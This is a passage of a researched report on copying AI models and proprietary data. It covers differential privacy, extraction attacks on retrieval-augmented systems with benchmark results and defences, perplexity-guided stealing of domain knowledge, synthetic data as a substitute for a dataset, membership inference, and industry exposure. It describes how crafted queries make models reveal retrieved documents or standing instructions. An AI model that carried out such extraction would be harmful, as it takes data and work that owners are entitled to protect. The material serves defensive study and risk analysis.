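$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in E] + \delta$$

for every such pair and every $E$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee also covers whatever the finished model writes.

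Suppose a bank trains a model on records that include a ten-digit account number. A model trained without the number would produce it with a probability of one in 10 billion. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 0$, including the record can multiply this probability by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the number remains safe. Deduplication still matters, because if the same number appears in ten records, the limit rises to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the probability could be as high as 5 per cent.

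The usual method limits how far each training example can change the weights and then adds random noise to the changes. The noise also hides useful patterns. A simple average shows how the cost in accuracy depends on the size of the dataset. If a company publishes the average of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, changing one record can move the average by at most $1/n$. It can achieve differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which produces an average error of $1/(n\varepsilon)$:

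| Records | Average error at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Average error at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Training a model is more complicated because the program adds noise at every step, but the noise again reduces accuracy most when the dataset is small. It also has a large effect on rare cases, such as an unusual type of fraud, because the model has few examples of them to learn from.

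Differential privacy protects individual records, not the dataset as a whole. A lender's model can keep every customer's record private and still reveal how income and debt predict default. Those patterns may be what a rival wants, either to build its own model or to generate substitute data.

### Documents the model searches

A retrieval database is in some ways easier to copy than training data, because the system passes the database's documents to the model as plain text. The system turns the question and every document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Someone copying the database has to make the system retrieve documents it hasn't retrieved before, and then make the model output their contents.

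Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six attacks on four databases: medical conversations, emails from the energy company Enron, Harry Potter text and Pokémon encyclopaedia entries. One of their measures is the number of different documents fetched, as a percentage of all documents fetched. It would be 100 if no document came up twice. These are the averages for three of the attacks:

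| Attack | How it chooses queries | No defence | With similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Moves away from documents already recovered | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| CopyBreak | Alternates between new subjects and text next to recovered passages | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | Asks natural questions and follows up productive topics | 24.5 | 31.3 |

The threshold discards documents that are not similar enough to the question. It works well against DGEA, whose queries are often strings of words that don't closely match any document. IKEA's score went up with the threshold, which suggests that it mostly removed repeats. DGEA also needed the same embedding model as the target system to do well, and an outsider may not know which model the system uses.

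The percentages do not measure how much of a database a copier would obtain. If a system fetches ten documents per question and a copier sends 200 questions, the system would fetch about 1,200 different documents at DGEA's rate. That is roughly 1 per cent of a database of 112,000 medical conversations, but it could be a large part of a small company's internal handbook.

The attacks also differ in how much of the original wording they recover. All but IKEA explicitly tell the model to repeat the documents. On a Vietnamese medical database, DGEA's output had a word-for-word overlap of 99 out of 100 with the retrieved text, compared with 2 for IKEA's. IKEA's ordinary questions mostly produce paraphrases, so a copier who uses it gets the facts without the original wording.

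This difference affects which defences work. Instructing the model to summarise documents reduced DGEA's overlap on the Vietnamese database from 99 to 13. But a summary can still include a price or a dosage, so this protects wording better than facts. A separate model that screened questions for signs of extraction stopped most of the attacks but not IKEA. Raising the similarity threshold far enough stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also kept the system from finding many documents that legitimate users needed.

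Another option is to rewrite the whole database in advance so that the original wording is never available. When Qi and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter and Pokémon databases, it reduced the similarity in meaning between the answers and the documents more than the other defences they compared, but the similarity still averaged 53 out of 100. They estimated that rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days.

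These defences apply equally to every user. An insurer could instead let its claims assistant search only the files that the current customer has a right to see. The system has to apply this rule before it fetches anything, because a model that has received a confidential file may reveal it even if told not to. A successful extraction attack would then give customers only what they could read anyway. The rule is less useful to a legal research service whose subscribers are allowed to read every document, since any of them could gradually collect the whole database.

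### A specialised model's knowledge

A copier may want a specialised model's knowledge of medicine or finance rather than any particular document. *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method that Liu and colleagues tested as QEDKS. The copier first asks general questions to find the field's terms, then asks what each term means, what types of it exist, what it does and what it is part of.

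The surrogate's own uncertainty determines which question the copier sends next. The measure is perplexity. For a surrogate's answer $a$ of $L$ tokens to the question $q$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_S(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the surrogate gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means that its uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between ten equally likely tokens each time. The program sends the question with the highest perplexity to the target. If the two models' answers differ too much, it also prompts the target to explain the surrogate's mistake.

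Li and colleagues limited each method to 500 queries and tested the surrogates on three medical and three financial tasks. These are the results for a surrogate based on Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| Test | Before | After Li and colleagues' method | After Model Leeching | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 49.0 | 62.0 | 58.1 | 75.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 55.3 | 74.9 | 74.3 | 80.1 |
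| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 24.7 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 64.9 |
| FOMC (US monetary policy) | 41.0 | 54.0 | 48.5 | 67.1 |
| HeadLine (financial news) | 78.7 | 83.9 | 80.4 | 88.3 |
| FPB (sentiment in financial text) | 65.9 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

The surrogate closed between 41 and 79 per cent of the gap to the target, depending on the test. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer such questions rather than from new medical or financial knowledge. Model Leeching, which collected answers to questions from public datasets, did almost as well on PubMedQA and better on ChemProt.

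The paper is also inconsistent about its target model. The results table lists ChatGPT-4.1, but the text describes specialised targets made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on medical and financial documents. If the target was ChatGPT-4.1, the experiment shows that a small model can learn more about medicine and finance from a larger general one, but not that the method can extract knowledge found only in a company's private data. The tests measure accuracy, and Li and colleagues do not report recovering any training documents.

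*Yes, My LoRD* (2024), which introduced another of the methods in Liu and colleagues' comparison, had already reported copying some specialised skills with fewer than 100 queries. The surrogates learned quickly from a few examples and then improved only slightly. According to the paper, they may perform poorly on tasks that require additional knowledge, such as translation and answering questions.

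The number of facts a copier collects is a poor measure of the owner's loss. *Let Them Steal* (2026) separates knowledge that makes a surrogate better at the target's tasks from knowledge that makes little or no difference. For example, training on facts about grammar would help a program that corrects essays much more than it would help a medical assistant. The paper uses this distinction to design a honeypot, a decoy for copiers. However, it defines valuable knowledge by improvement across a set of tasks, so it could miss a single valuable secret. One unpublished drug trial result might matter a great deal to a competitor without changing a surrogate's score on any medical exam.

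## Synthetic data as a substitute for a proprietary dataset

A copier may be able to use synthetic data instead of the original records in a proprietary dataset. It can rewrite each record in new words, train a generator on a sample of the records, or show a general language model a few examples and ask for thousands more. Each method requires less of the owner's data than the one before and usually produces a less valuable substitute.

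Suppose a publisher prepares medical students for exams with a database of 50,000 questions. Each has an answer, a doctor's explanation and the percentage of students who got it right. One question describes a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. She starts the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and develops a persistent nosebleed. The answer is that the antibiotic slowed the breakdown of warfarin in her body, and 64 per cent of students got it right. A rival that wants to train its own medical tutor could build three different substitutes:

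| | Rewriting | Trained generator | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the publisher | All 50,000 questions | A sample, perhaps 5,000 | The format and perhaps five examples |
| Warfarin question | Same content, new words | Perhaps something similar | Perhaps something similar, from general medical knowledge |
| Mix of subjects | The publisher's | Close to the sample's | Whatever the rival requests |
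| Student results | Kept | Realistic overall, invented for each question | Guesses |

### Rewriting each item

The rival first needs the full text of every question, perhaps from a subscription or a leak. A language model then rewords each question, or lists its facts and writes a new question from them. The new version might describe a man with unexplained bruises who takes the same two drugs. The 64 per cent figure would still be informative, though new wording can make a question easier or harder.

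Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues (2025), in *Project Alexandria*, tested how much information survives when a model reduces scholarly papers to facts. They propose this as a way to share research that copyright restricts. Their program splits a text into passages of 200 to 500 tokens. For each passage, a model lists the things mentioned, their properties and the relations between them, without copying the wording. Another model wrote multiple-choice questions about the originals. These are the scores of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, in per cent:

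| Source of the questions | No text | Extracted facts | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 42.3 | 93.4 | 97.2 |
| Physics abstracts | 34.2 | 93.0 | 95.3 |
| Full medical papers | 47.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Full physics papers | 49.5 | 83.5 | 90.7 |

The loss was small for abstracts and larger for full papers. It also depended on the model. Mistral Small, for example, scored 90.2 per cent on the full medical papers when given the facts and 94.6 per cent when given the originals. The experiment measured whether a model could find an answer in the facts, which is easier than learning medicine by training on them.

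Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that extraction can introduce false statements and handles tables and proofs poorly. Small changes matter in a medical question. If the model replaced the antibiotic's name with "an antibiotic", the warfarin question would lose its main clue, because many antibiotics affect warfarin much less. An error rate of 2 per cent would spoil 1,000 of the 50,000 questions, and the rival would need medical expertise to find them. Economic historians raised a similar concern in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), where they used a language model to rewrite historical texts in a simpler style. The model replaced over half the words in each text, and they warned that it had probably changed some of the meaning.

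### Training a generator on a sample

A generator needs real records to learn from, but not the whole database. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) tested generators for data in tables, the simplest of which copies the frequencies in each column separately. If 10 per cent of the publisher's questions are about pregnancy and half its patients are men, about 2,500 of this generator's 50,000 records would be pregnancy questions about men. More advanced generators avoid such mistakes by learning how the columns are related.

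A copier can imitate a text dataset by fine-tuning a language model on it and sampling new texts from the model. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) did this with Mistral 7B and two public datasets, one of 43,296 film review excerpts labelled positive or negative and one of 120,000 news articles labelled by subject. Every training example began with a short prompt that stated the label. They then used the same prompts to sample a synthetic dataset with the same size and mix of labels as the original.

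The rival could label its sample of medical questions by subject and difficulty and follow the same steps. If students find the publisher's pharmacology questions harder than its anatomy questions, the generator could reproduce that pattern. But no student has answered the generated questions, so the percentage given for each one would be made up.

### Prompting a general model

The free samples on the publisher's page may be all the rival needs for this method. The rival describes the format to a general model, shows it the samples and asks for questions on a long list of topics. It then removes duplicates and checks the answers. Gudibande and colleagues created their 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in much the same way, starting from ten examples.

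A copier may not need examples from a dataset to imitate its appearance. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) prompted a general-purpose model to write emails resembling Enron's, using only knowledge of the basic format. They made the emails for privacy tests, not to replace the real ones.

The medical content comes from the general model, so the rival learns little from the publisher except how to present that content. But the general model's owner may forbid this use of its answers, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to check the licence of the model that generates the synthetic data as carefully as the licence of the data being replaced.

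A general model can also reproduce someone's data unintentionally. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that a programming dataset generated by GPT-3.5 contained reworded versions of 12.8 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a public programming test. If the publisher's questions had leaked online before the general model was trained, some of them might reappear in the same way.

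### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

To find out whether synthetic data is a useful substitute, researchers train one model on it and another on the same amount of real data, then test both on real records that neither has seen. Meeus and colleagues did this with a small text classifier. On film reviews, its accuracy was 92.3 per cent after training on real data and 91.5 per cent after training on synthetic data. On news articles, the figures were 94.4 and 90.0 per cent.

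These results apply only to the task tested. A classifier can sort news into four subjects without learning much about any particular event. Similarly, synthetic medical questions might be enough to train a good subject classifier but not a good medical tutor.

### Distance to the nearest real record

Other measures look for signs that the synthetic data is too close to the original. The distance to the closest record, or DCR, compares a synthetic record $s$ with every record $x$ in the real training set $D$ and keeps the smallest distance:

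$$\text{DCR}(s) = \min_{x \in D} d(s, x)$$

For tabular data, the distance $d$ between two records might be the sum of the differences between their numeric values plus the number of categories that don't match. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) presented distance to closest record (DCR) as a "copy-protection measure" for synthetic patient records.

A small distance does not prove copying, because two real patients can also be very similar. Testers therefore set aside some real records before training the generator. They measure how far each of these records is from the training set and find the distance that only the closest 5 per cent fall below. The synthetic data passes if no more than 5 per cent of its records are closer to the training set than that. *ReMIA* (2026) describes another version, which measures the share of training records that are closer to the synthetic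 data than to the records set aside. A share well above 50 per cent suggests a leak.

A synthetic dataset of 50,000 records could pass the 5 per cent rule even if 2,000 of them, or 4 per cent, were slightly altered copies, as long as the rest were far enough from the original records. A separate check for exact matches would not find the altered copies.

Yao and colleagues compared DCR with membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. They measured the success of membership inference by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. To attack one record, they trained 1,000 generators, half of them with the record, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their output.

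They tried three generators on three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed both the DCR test and a stricter version with two additional checks. But membership inference reached an AUC above 0.8 for some of the unusual records they targeted. In one combination, they attacked every training record and reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for 20 per cent of them. Datasets that failed the DCR test were no easier to attack than those that passed.

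### Membership inference from synthetic text alone

Meeus and colleagues tested whether an attacker who sees only the synthetic text, and can't query the generator, can identify its training data. They prepared 1,000 canaries, inserted about half of them into the training data 12 times each, and left the others out. The most successful attack counted pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text. If $C$ is the number of times a word or pair occurs and $V$ is the number of different words, the estimated chance that $w_j$ follows $w_{j-1}$ is

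$$P(w_j \mid w_{j-1}) = \frac{C(w_{j-1}, w_j) + 1}{C(w_{j-1}) + V}$$

Suppose the rival's synthetic questions use 10,000 different words, and "persistent" occurs 500 times, followed by "nosebleed" 20 times. Adding 1 to the pair's count and 10,000 to the count for "persistent" gives an estimated probability of 21/10,500, or 0.002, that "nosebleed" comes next. If a generator that had never seen the warfarin question wrote the pair only 9 times, the estimate would be about half as large. The attacker multiplies the estimates for all the pairs in a canary, then divides the product by the average product for generators known to have trained with or without that canary.

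These are the AUCs for canaries that resembled the rest of the dataset:

| Dataset | Access to the generator | Synthetic text, word pairs | Synthetic text, shared words | Synthetic text, similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| News | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |

The word-pair attack worked even though the generator rarely repeated long phrases, because the evidence lay mostly in small changes to how often words appeared together. In a related experiment with 50-word canaries, the synthetic text contained an average of 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences when the generator had trained on that canary, and 4.1 when it hadn't.

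The result shows that synthetic text leaks information, but it would be weak evidence about any single question. The attack identified 10 per cent of the review canaries and 5 per cent of the news canaries in the training data, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the outsiders. The attack also assumed that the attacker had the rest of the private dataset and knew how the generator was trained. A publisher has its own questions but would probably have to guess how a rival trained its generator, and the rival might never release the synthetic data.

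Mitchell and colleagues fine-tune a second language model on the synthetic data and check whether the canaries become more probable. They report that this test detects leaks considerably better than counting word pairs, because the model can combine faint traces from across the dataset. An owner who publishes synthetic data can limit such leaks with differential privacy, the subject of *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025).

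### What a low overlap score misses

Overlap scores measure shared wording, so they are a poor measure of shared content. A common score divides the number of five-word sequences that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. When Schuhmann and colleagues used Gemini to extract facts from texts, the score between the facts and the original texts averaged 0.9 per cent, and 2.3 per cent among the most similar twentieth. Models could still use those facts to answer most of the questions about the original texts.

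Yang and colleagues showed that a model can also learn from reworded material. When they trained Llama 2 13B on reworded questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, its score on the test rose from 54.8 to 85.9 per cent. A standard overlap check did not detect the connection between the training text and the test.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for test problems in the published training data of Olmo 3. They collected pairs of problems with the same content but different wording, then applied the filters that developers use to remove test questions. The best filter caught 6.5 per cent of the pairs from one programming test and under 0.3 per cent from another.

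In one comparison, training on exact copies and training on reworded versions each raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning test, by about 20 percentage points. On MBPP, a programming test, exact copies raised accuracy on the copied problems by 17 points, but reworded versions raised it by only 2. Rewording can therefore preserve nearly all of a dataset's training value or lose much of it, depending on the task.

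An owner who can query the rival's finished model faces a similar problem. Models usually give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the owner can compare its records with similar text that was not in the model's training data. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that this test got a perfect AUC of 1.000 on a model trained on Wikipedia articles, but only 0.539, barely better than guessing, on a model trained on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style. The paper's remedy is to try 23 writing styles to find one that the model seems to have been trained on, then rewrite the owner's text in that style before testing. This consistently improved detection in the paper's experiments.

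A test that averages over many records can produce a low score even when some records were copied exactly. *CoRTeC* (2026) passed off 900 real rows as synthetic and checked for exact matches. The score was only 0.098, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The test included 1,500 training records, most of which were presumably not among the 900 copied rows.

### Rare cases and inherited errors

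Synthetic data can easily miss rare cases. If three of the publisher's 50,000 questions concern an unusual disease, a random sample of 5,000 has a 73 per cent chance of containing none of them. The generator would then have no examples of the disease to learn from.

A generator can also omit rare cases that it has seen. Meeus and colleagues used a common sampling rule that considers only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95 per cent. Under this rule, a disease name with a probability of 0.1 per cent at some point in the text would probably never be chosen at that point. They found that the generator memorised very unusual canaries well but left little trace of them in the synthetic text. As the canaries became more unusual, the AUC of the attack on the synthetic text fell towards 0.5.

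Rewriting the publisher's questions preserves the rare ones, but also the publisher's mistakes. If the publisher later corrects an answer, the rival's version stays wrong unless the rival obtains the correction. If the rival instead generates questions with a general model, a single error about a drug could appear in hundreds of them, and a tutor trained on those questions would learn the error thoroughly.

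### Training repeatedly on generated data

These losses can accumulate if a developer trains a generator on synthetic data, uses that generator to produce the next training set and repeats the process. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, known as model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

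Chance alone can cause such a loss, even if every generator perfectly reproduces the proportions in its training data. Starting from the three rare questions in 50,000, each new set of the same size will contain three on average, but sometimes one will contain none. After that, no later generator can learn about the disease. The chance that it has disappeared is 5 per cent after one round, 39 per cent after five and 60 per cent after ten. Real generators also add their own errors. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) describes the extreme outcome, total collapse, in which the model always produces the same token.

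*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if developers keep the real data and add each round of synthetic data to it. In the medical example, the three original questions would then remain in every training set. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on this growing mixture can still do worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites theoretical work in which collapse persists despite mixing real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. Researchers disagree partly because they use "collapse" to mean anything from a loss of variety to errors that grow without limit.

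A rival that generates one substitute dataset and trains one tutor on it would avoid most of the damage from repeated rounds of generation and training. To keep producing new versions, it would need to mix in real data. A rival that started with five sample questions would have almost no real data from the publisher, but it could use public medical questions.

### Evidence of commercial use

There is little evidence that companies have used synthetic data to replace a proprietary dataset against its owner's wishes. Li and colleagues simulated "data laundering", their term for rewriting protected data to hide its origin. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a legal paper, argues from a hypothetical case in which one model trains on copyrighted works and a second trains on the first model's output. Perhaps the closest real dispute is Thomson Reuters v. Ross, in which people,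 not a model, wrote training questions based on a legal publisher's summaries.

Reworded material appears in real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's data contained at least one equivalent problem for every problem in MBPP and for 76 per cent of those in CodeForces, both programming tests. But these tests are public, and many of the matches probably arose without copying, since programmers write about the same common problems in different words. The Chinese campaigns described earlier mostly involved collecting a model's answers, and the reports do not show that any of the companies generated a substitute for a particular private dataset.

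Companies have a motive to substitute synthetic data for a proprietary dataset. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, synthetic data appeals partly because it avoids the unclear legal status of text collected from the internet. Companies that did this would also be hard to catch, because rewriting removes the shared wording that usually reveals copying, and few commercial developers publish their training data the way Olmo's developers do.

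## Which industries are most exposed

No organisation appears to publish a reliable count of model copying by industry. A copier who pays for access looks like any other customer, so many victims would never know. Company surveys on AI security mostly cover other problems. In May 2026 the security vendor Check Point reported that 54 per cent of respondents had experienced an AI-related incident, according to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*. The survey's three categories were unauthorised use of AI, attacks that used AI-generated content, and sensitive data leaking to or through AI services, none of which covers a rival copying a model by querying it.

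The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but that finding concerns theft and leaks of the files themselves. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that model extraction and inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) accounted for a quarter of the AI security articles it counted from 2020 to 2024. That share reflects what academics study, which may differ from what attackers do. Because these figures don't measure how often each industry's models are copied through queries, any comparison of industries has to rest on individual cases and on how each industry sells its products.

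### Five conditions that raise exposure

Copying does more harm to a company whose value lies in a model's behaviour or a curated dataset. A copy of a bank's chatbot is of little use to another bank, because customers choose a bank for its accounts and interest rates. A company that sells answers to medical questions is more exposed, because it offers customers much less besides those answers.

A model is also more exposed if outsiders can send it many questions of their own choosing. A coding assistant accepts almost anything a subscriber types, whereas outsiders testing a payment network's fraud detector need a real card for every test and learn only whether the payment went through.

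Copying is also easier when answers are quick to check. A program can run generated code against tests in seconds and discard whatever fails, while a proposed drug may need months of laboratory work before anyone knows whether the model was right.

The copy must then find buyers. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China found that American companies adopt Chinese open models because of their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. A cheaper copy can evidently compete for the same customers even if it is slightly worse. Competing is harder where customers need more than the model. A hospital, for example, can't simply replace an approved diagnostic product with an unapproved copy.

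Finally, industries are more exposed when the law gives their data little protection. Copyright covers the wording of a novel but not the facts in a supplier list, and terms of service bind only those who agreed to them.

These conditions do not count equally. If outsiders can reach neither the model nor the data, the other four hardly matter.

### What practitioners report

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and asked each to name the attack that would affect it most. Six chose model stealing, the second most common answer after poisoning (tampering with training data), which ten chose. (The answers add up to 29, as do the paper's counts of organisations by sector, so there may be a small error.) Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity and only two in banking, so the sample is too uneven to compare industries.

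For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. Five described attacks on machine-learning systems, three involving misleading inputs and two involving poisoning. Nobody described model stealing, but this is weak evidence that it was rare, because a copied model works as well as before, while a misled or poisoned one makes mistakes that its owner may notice.

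The team found no statistical link between an organisation's industry and whether it had experienced an attack, but the two largest groups, healthcare and IT security, had only 18 and 15 people. Practitioners who considered model stealing irrelevant most often said that it did not fit their use of AI (13 replies) or that outsiders could not query their models (7). Three said they replaced their models so often that a copy would soon lose its value. Those who took it seriously most often mentioned intellectual property (8), followed by harm to the business and profit for a competitor (5 each).

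A larger survey asked about access directly. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners how many queries outsiders could send to a model they worked on:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
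| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

About 24 per cent of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, the limit in Liu and colleagues' main comparison of copying methods. In a separate count, 35.3 per cent let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, both of which a copier needs. For 4.1 per cent, outsiders could obtain the model itself, so they would not need to copy it through queries.

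These figures may understate the risk from rivals, because the questionnaire counted clients as insiders, along with employees. A respondent whose model was open to any paying customer could have reported that outsiders had no access. The sample is also too small to compare industries usefully. Healthcare made up 15.5 per cent of respondents, but finance and insurance only 4.8 per cent, or about 13 people.

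Newer survey evidence is scarce. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues questioned just 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), and they recruited some of them through a conference in 2023.

### Companies whose own models can be queried

AI developers fit the conditions best and have reported by far the most copying. Google (2026) said it had stopped frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world, so the copiers are not all Chinese laboratories. According to Android Authority, one campaign sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce its reasoning across different tasks and in languages other than English.

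Google, which sells security services, expects other businesses with AI models to face similar attempts. John Hultquist, chief analyst at its threat intelligence group, has given the hypothetical example of a model trained on a century of a firm's secret thinking about trading.

Software companies are exposed for the same reasons, and code is unusually easy to check. The NSA, CISA and FBI list software engineering or coding among the skills that Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun took from American models. MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and refine its own software. A customer like this mixes ordinary requests with requests meant for training, which makes the copying harder to notice.

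There is less evidence that smaller coding-tool companies are exposed. Many rent their main model, so its provider bears most of the loss if someone copies it. The companies' own asset may be their record of which suggestions programmers accepted and how they corrected the rest. A rival can't download that record through queries, but it could imitate a model trained on it. No tool maker seems to have publicly reported such a case, so this exposure is an inference.

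The agencies also list skills from other industries. They say DeepSeek sought legal skills, creative and occupational writing, and the ability to act as a coach or assistant, while Alibaba sought customer service dialogue and the creation of images and characters. This is good evidence of demand, but the named targets were models such as Claude and GPT, not products from legal publishers or customer service companies. A copier who wants legal skill may find it easier to query a general model, and the specialised company may then lose customers even though no one copied its product.

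**Legal research.** Court opinions in the United States are not copyrighted, so much of a research service's value lies in the summaries and classifications its editors write. Thomson Reuters v. Ross concerned training questions based on such summaries, not queries to a model. Legal publishers now sell AI assistants that search their databases, which gives subscribers another way to collect the editors' work. This exposure is inferred from the experiments on retrieval databases. Legal answers take longer to check than code because someone has to read the cited opinions.

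**Medical reference and diagnostics.** OpenEvidence, which offers doctors an AI reference tool, sued its rival Pathway Medical in 2025, accusing it of using crafted questions to obtain the tool's standing instructions. Li and colleagues' experiment with medical questions provides some further evidence that reference tools are exposed. The public can't normally query diagnostic models that read scans. A hospital that uses one could collect its answers, but would need many suitable scans. A rival that trained a copy on those answers would still need regulatory approval to sell it. The exposure of diagnostic models is inferred, and these obstacles probably make it lower than that of reference tools.

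**Drug and protein design.** AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Its terms forbid using the predictions to train similar structure-prediction models. The company had good reason to expect such training to work, because it trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model. Confirming a structure in a laboratory is slow, but a copier could use AlphaFold's confidence scores to keep only the most confident predictions. The ban shows that Google DeepMind saw a risk, but no violation is publicly known. Drug companies that use models only internally are much less exposed, because outsiders can't query those models.

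**Finance.** A lender's credit-scoring model may be easy to copy if the lender sells scores through an API and the model is as simple as a logistic regression. A trading firm has no reason to let outsiders query its model. For financial publishers, the data is often worth more than the model. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, partly on financial documents it had gathered over decades. It did not release the weights, partly because outsiders might extract the documents from them. Apart from this documented precaution, the exposure of financial companies is inferred.

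### Companies whose data sits in someone else's model

A publisher can be exposed without running any AI system. If an AI developer has trained a model on the publisher's books, anyone who can query the model can try to extract them. The publisher doesn't see those queries and can't limit them or filter the answers, so it depends on the developer to do so or on a court to order it.

The evidence for this route is strong for popular books, since Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of some novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Disney and Universal made a similar complaint about images in June 2025, when they sued the image-generation company Midjourney, alleging that it reproduced their characters. Neither example fits all five conditions, because copyright protects novels and film characters fairly well, and few readers would replace a novel with text pieced together from hundreds of chatbot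 answers. Publishers of reference works may have more to lose, because a reader who gets a fact from a chatbot may have no reason to buy the book.

Confidential data can reach an AI provider through a company's own staff. In Check Point's survey, 32 per cent of respondents reported sensitive data leaking to or through AI services, according to IT Brew. Anthropic describes one case in which an engineer exposed several Chinese companies' internal code while using Kimi. Such a leak helps a competitor only if the provider or an intermediary keeps the material and trains on it, and the finished model reproduces it or has learned something useful from it. Many providers promise business customers not to train on their data, which prevents this if they keep the promise.

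Manufacturers mostly belong in this group. Much of their valuable data is machine settings, test results and defect records, which rarely appear on the public internet. In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industrial use, according to the Reuters review in The Straits Times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be reused many times. A factory could, for example, pay to use a large model to write thousands of repair instructions, then train a small model on them and run it without paying for each answer.

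Reuters' findings show demand for cheap industrial models, but not that anyone has copied a manufacturer's processes. A general model would contain little information about one factory's private settings unless someone had supplied them. A manufacturer that builds a model into a machine faces a more direct risk, because the buyer may be able to query the model without limit or examine its files. One practitioner in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey dismissed model stealing as a concern, saying that an attacker would probably know the model on such a device anyway.

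### The industries compared

In this table, "inferred" means that some of the conditions apply but no public case is known.

| Industry | Main asset | Likely route | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Model behaviour and reasoning traces | Queries spread over many accounts | Strong: several developers' reports, and papers by researchers who trained on the answers |
| Software and coding tools | Programming skill, records of users' corrections | Queries, with answers checked by running the code | Strong for AI developers' coding models; inferred for smaller tool makers |
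| Publishing and entertainment | Text, images and characters | Extraction from models that other companies run | Strong for popular books; lawsuits over characters |
| Legal research | Editors' summaries and classifications | Training material derived from the summaries; queries to AI assistants | Moderate for derived material, from one lawsuit; inferred for assistants |
| Medical reference | Standing instructions, curated medical knowledge | Crafted questions, or training on answers | Moderate: allegations in one lawsuit and a small experiment |
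| Medical diagnostics | Models trained on patient data | A customer's own scans and the model's answers | Inferred |
| Drug and protein design | Structure predictors, unpublished laboratory data | Training on predictions | Licence restriction documented; copying inferred |
| Finance | Scoring and trading models, curated data | Queries to scoring services; extraction from a released model | One documented precaution; copying inferred |
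| Manufacturing | Process data, models built into machines | Leaks through outside AI services; direct access to a machine | Demand documented; copying inferred |

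## Restricting, monitoring and altering what an API returns

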